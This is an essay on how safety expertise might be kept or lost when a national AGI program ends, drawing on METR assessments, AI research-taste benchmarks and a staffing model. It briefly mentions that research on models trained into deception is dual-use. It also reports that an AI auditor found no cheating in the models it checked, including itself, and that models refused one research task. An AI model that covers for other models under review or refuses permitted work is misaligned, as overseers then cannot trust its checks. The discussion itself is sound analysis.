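In 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers of the published version must trust METR's interpretation. The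 engineers who took apart NASA's F-1 engine had a similar problem, because the drawings they had showed the builders' decisions without the reasons for them.

METR's staff still know what the redacted passages contain. If they scattered, a new team would start from the published version unless Anthropic agreed to show it the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the company and see the full report. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

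An AGI program can hand over its work to a successor even if that work is classified. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's secrets along with its staff, and Los Alamos still teaches classified knowledge to new employees once they have clearances. Classification would cause problems if safety duties passed to a civilian body whose staff lacked clearances, or if former staff could not discuss their findings with new colleagues.

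Radiation safety also had the advantage that exposure limits reveal little about how to build a bomb, so Karl Morgan could explain in a magazine in 1948 how plants protected their workers. AI safety findings may be harder to separate from the technology. An explanation of how a training method made a model deceptive also describes the training method, and a government racing a rival might classify both.

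Secrecy could also weaken the case for funding a successor. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that even they received little information. If members of Congress never heard what an AGI project's safety staff had found, they would have little reason to keep paying that staff.

### How much of the safety work AI could do

AI now does a good deal of AI research, so a successor body might need fewer people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small trial, found that people using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Their task was to make a training program run faster, and speed is easy to measure.

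*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose experiments well. A model or a human expert decided what to try on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate AI system wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for 40 hours. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and the best expert attempt became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

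The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

These results support using a smaller staff for work that a computer can score. Finding hazards often can't be scored this way, because nobody can measure how much danger remains. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to that situation by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

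They also found that models were worse than experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A safety tester that rarely repeats its tests could conclude that a system is safe when it passed once by chance.

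*TasteVal* does not test the choice of which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer for safety research. Experienced researchers compared research proposals, and the paper measures how often models preferred the same ones. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. The paper puts agreement among the researchers at 77 percent. The margin of error for each model was about 10 points, and the researchers had discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, which the models could not do.

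The researchers worked in pairs, and Baig and colleagues measured how often each pair's preferences matched those of a different pair. The figure was 53 percent before discussion. After discussion, it was 68 percent among judgments made with strong confidence. Each pair was compared with people it had not talked to, so the rise was not just colleagues persuading each other. Some disagreements had come from one person misreading a proposal. A scattered staff would lose these conversations even if every member kept working on safety.

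METR's November results also show models lagging on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if the bar was lower than usefulness. Either way, the models are improving quickly at work that safety staff do.

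The slowest part of safety work limits how many fewer people AI allows it to employ. Suppose that 60 percent of the work has checkable answers and AI makes it ten times faster, while the other 40 percent depends on human judgment and does not speed up. The work then takes 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46 of its former time, so 460 people could do what 1,000 did before. Even if AI did the checkable part instantly, the work would still need 400 people.

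The amount of work would grow, though. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI-run research probably accounts for most of the increase. If companies can automate building models more easily than judging hazards, safety staff will fall behind even as they become more productive. Barnett and Scher want a national project to prepare by collecting detailed, well-scoped safety problems for AI systems to work on, because expert time will be scarce when those systems arrive. Such a list could also help a successor body, but only experienced people can write a good one.

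Automation also makes safety staff depend on the systems they check. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor built on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating by the models they tested. It flagged none of the final results from the leading models, including Opus 5.5 itself. This may well be correct, since the tasks made cheating difficult. But people mainly confirmed the cases the auditor flagged, so they could easily miss a form of cheating it did not recognize. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused one of the eight tasks. A public body that relied on a company's model would need another way to do the work the model refused, and reviewers who could tell when its answers were wrong.

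### What AI can recover

AI might also restore knowledge that departing staff took with them. For example, a company called Math, Inc., gave its AI system only the published paper on how to pack spheres as tightly as possible in 24 dimensions. Scientific American reports that the system turned the paper into about 120,000 lines of code for Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The code has since passed verification. A new team could therefore recover the whole argument without access to the original mathematician. The company's systems can also correct minor errors in papers.

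Anthropic's agents failed in their first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, they soon lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after the company moved them to a platform that tracked which statements depended on which others. About 7 percent of the substantive lines in the final proof came from the failed attempts. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that the finished proof took about eleven days and contains no unproved placeholders.

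A proof is easier to recover than judgment about hazards. The agents had an exact statement to prove, which did not change while they worked, and Lean checked each step. They could fail thousands of times and lose only computing time. An engineer judging a damaged O-ring has no such checker and may discover a mistake only when a spacecraft breaks apart. The relevant fact may also not appear in any document, as with the Fogbank impurity, although an AI system might have suggested the experiments that found it.

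AI projects have one advantage over older technologies, which is that a successor can store an exact copy of a model and run it again, whereas Fogbank's new makers had to rebuild a factory. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, repeated 24 of their experiments nine times each to measure how much the results varied. If a closing program kept its models, test records and code, later staff could rerun old safety tests, and AI systems could search the records for trends like the O-ring damage that NASA's safety offices missed. The staff would need suitable computers and permission to use the models, and they would still have to decide which trends mattered. A government might also have good reasons to destroy dangerous models.

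### A hypothetical staff of 1,000

In a hypothetical example, an AGI project ends with 1,000 safety staff, and the government can close their program, transfer them to an existing agency, or place them in a legally protected institute. The yearly departure rates are assumed, and newcomers leave at the same rate as everyone else.

| | Closure | Transfer | Protected institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who leave each year | 40% | 20% | 10% |
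| Departures replaced | None | Half | All |
| Staff after five years | 78 | 590 | 1,000 |
| Original staff among them | 78 | 328 | 590 |
| Five-person teams still complete, out of 200 | 0 | About 1 | About 14 |

After closure, 60 percent of the staff remain from each year to the next, which leaves 1,000 × 0.6⁵ = 78 people after five years. Even with replacements, the transferred staff shrinks by 10 percent a year, to 1,000 × 0.9⁵ = 590, and only 1,000 × 0.8⁵ = 328 of the original members remain. The institute stays at full size and keeps 1,000 × 0.9⁵ = 590 of its original staff. The last row assumes that people leave independently of one another.

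The rates are not extreme. OpenAI's AGI safety researchers may have left at a higher rate in 2024 than the one in the closure column, and the nuclear weapons complex could expect to lose critical workers to retirement at a lower rate than the one in the institute column.

Headcount overstates how much the transfer would preserve. The agency would keep 59 percent of the posts, but only a third of the people who had worked on the project and almost none of the original teams. Even the protected institute would lose most of its teams, so it would need to pass on knowledge continually, as the weapons laboratories try to do.

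AI could narrow the gap in output. If 460 people could do the work that once took 1,000, as in the earlier calculation, the transferred staff would have some capacity to spare as long as the workload did not grow. The 78 people left after closure would still be far too few to do that work.

Some of the lost experience would also have gone out of date. If most benchmarks last less than two years, few of the original staff's tests would still be useful after five. Weapons designers of the 1980s could apply their experience to the same weapons decades later, but AI safety staff would face new systems almost every year. Keeping every veteran would therefore matter less than it did in weapons design, and continuing the research would matter more, because an organization that stopped for five years would return to models it had never studied.

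The example covers only staffing. An institute with all 1,000 posts filled could still lose access to new models, as Britain's institute briefly did in 2026.

### Too few cases, and no way to rerun history

One objection to forecasting from these programs is that they are few and were not chosen at random. Even if eight crash programs had been drawn at random and safety work had shrunk after four of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all such programs followed by a decline in safety work would run from about 16 to 84 percent. The real cases are less informative than a random sample because they overlap. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge belong to both the wartime project and the later weapons program, and all the main examples come from the United States and Britain.

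The surviving records are uneven too. Much of what outsiders know about NASA's safety offices comes from inquiries into fatal accidents, which look for failures and usually find them. A safety office that prevented accidents for decades would not prompt such an inquiry. But organizations that lasted have had more chances to write their own histories, and famous programs are mostly ones that achieved something.

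The objection is strong against any claim about how often safety capacity shrinks, but weaker against an account of how it shrank in a particular case. Auditors could show from NASA's budgets that project offices controlled its safety money, and one well-documented case is enough to establish that this can happen. Whether it would happen in an AGI project depends on how much the project resembled NASA. Barnett and Scher also ask researchers to study past nationalizations of industry, which may be a closer match if the government takes over existing companies.

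The second objection is that the capacity might never have existed without the crash program. Health physics grew out of the Manhattan Project, and the genome project's ethics program made the NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics. A program that trains 1,000 people and keeps 328 has lost two-thirds of its staff, but the country may still have 328 more safety experts than it otherwise would have. Some of those who left will also use their skills elsewhere.

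In the 1940s, few people knew how to protect workers from large amounts of radiation. AI safety, by contrast, already has researchers in companies, universities and public institutes, and a crash program would probably recruit many of them. Suppose that 400 of the program's 1,000 staff came from existing safety teams, that those teams did not refill the posts, and that all 400 would otherwise have stayed. After closure and five years of departures, 78 people remain in the program and 922 have left. At least 322 of those who left, or 35 percent, would have to be doing safety work elsewhere for the field to have as many safety researchers as it did before the program.

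A full comparison would also have to count the danger the program itself created, though some of that danger might exist anyway, because companies might build AGI without a national project. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each path by judgment rather than measurement. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both under a national project and under today's light regulation. They rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation but low under a national project, because the project could keep dangerous systems out of more people's hands.
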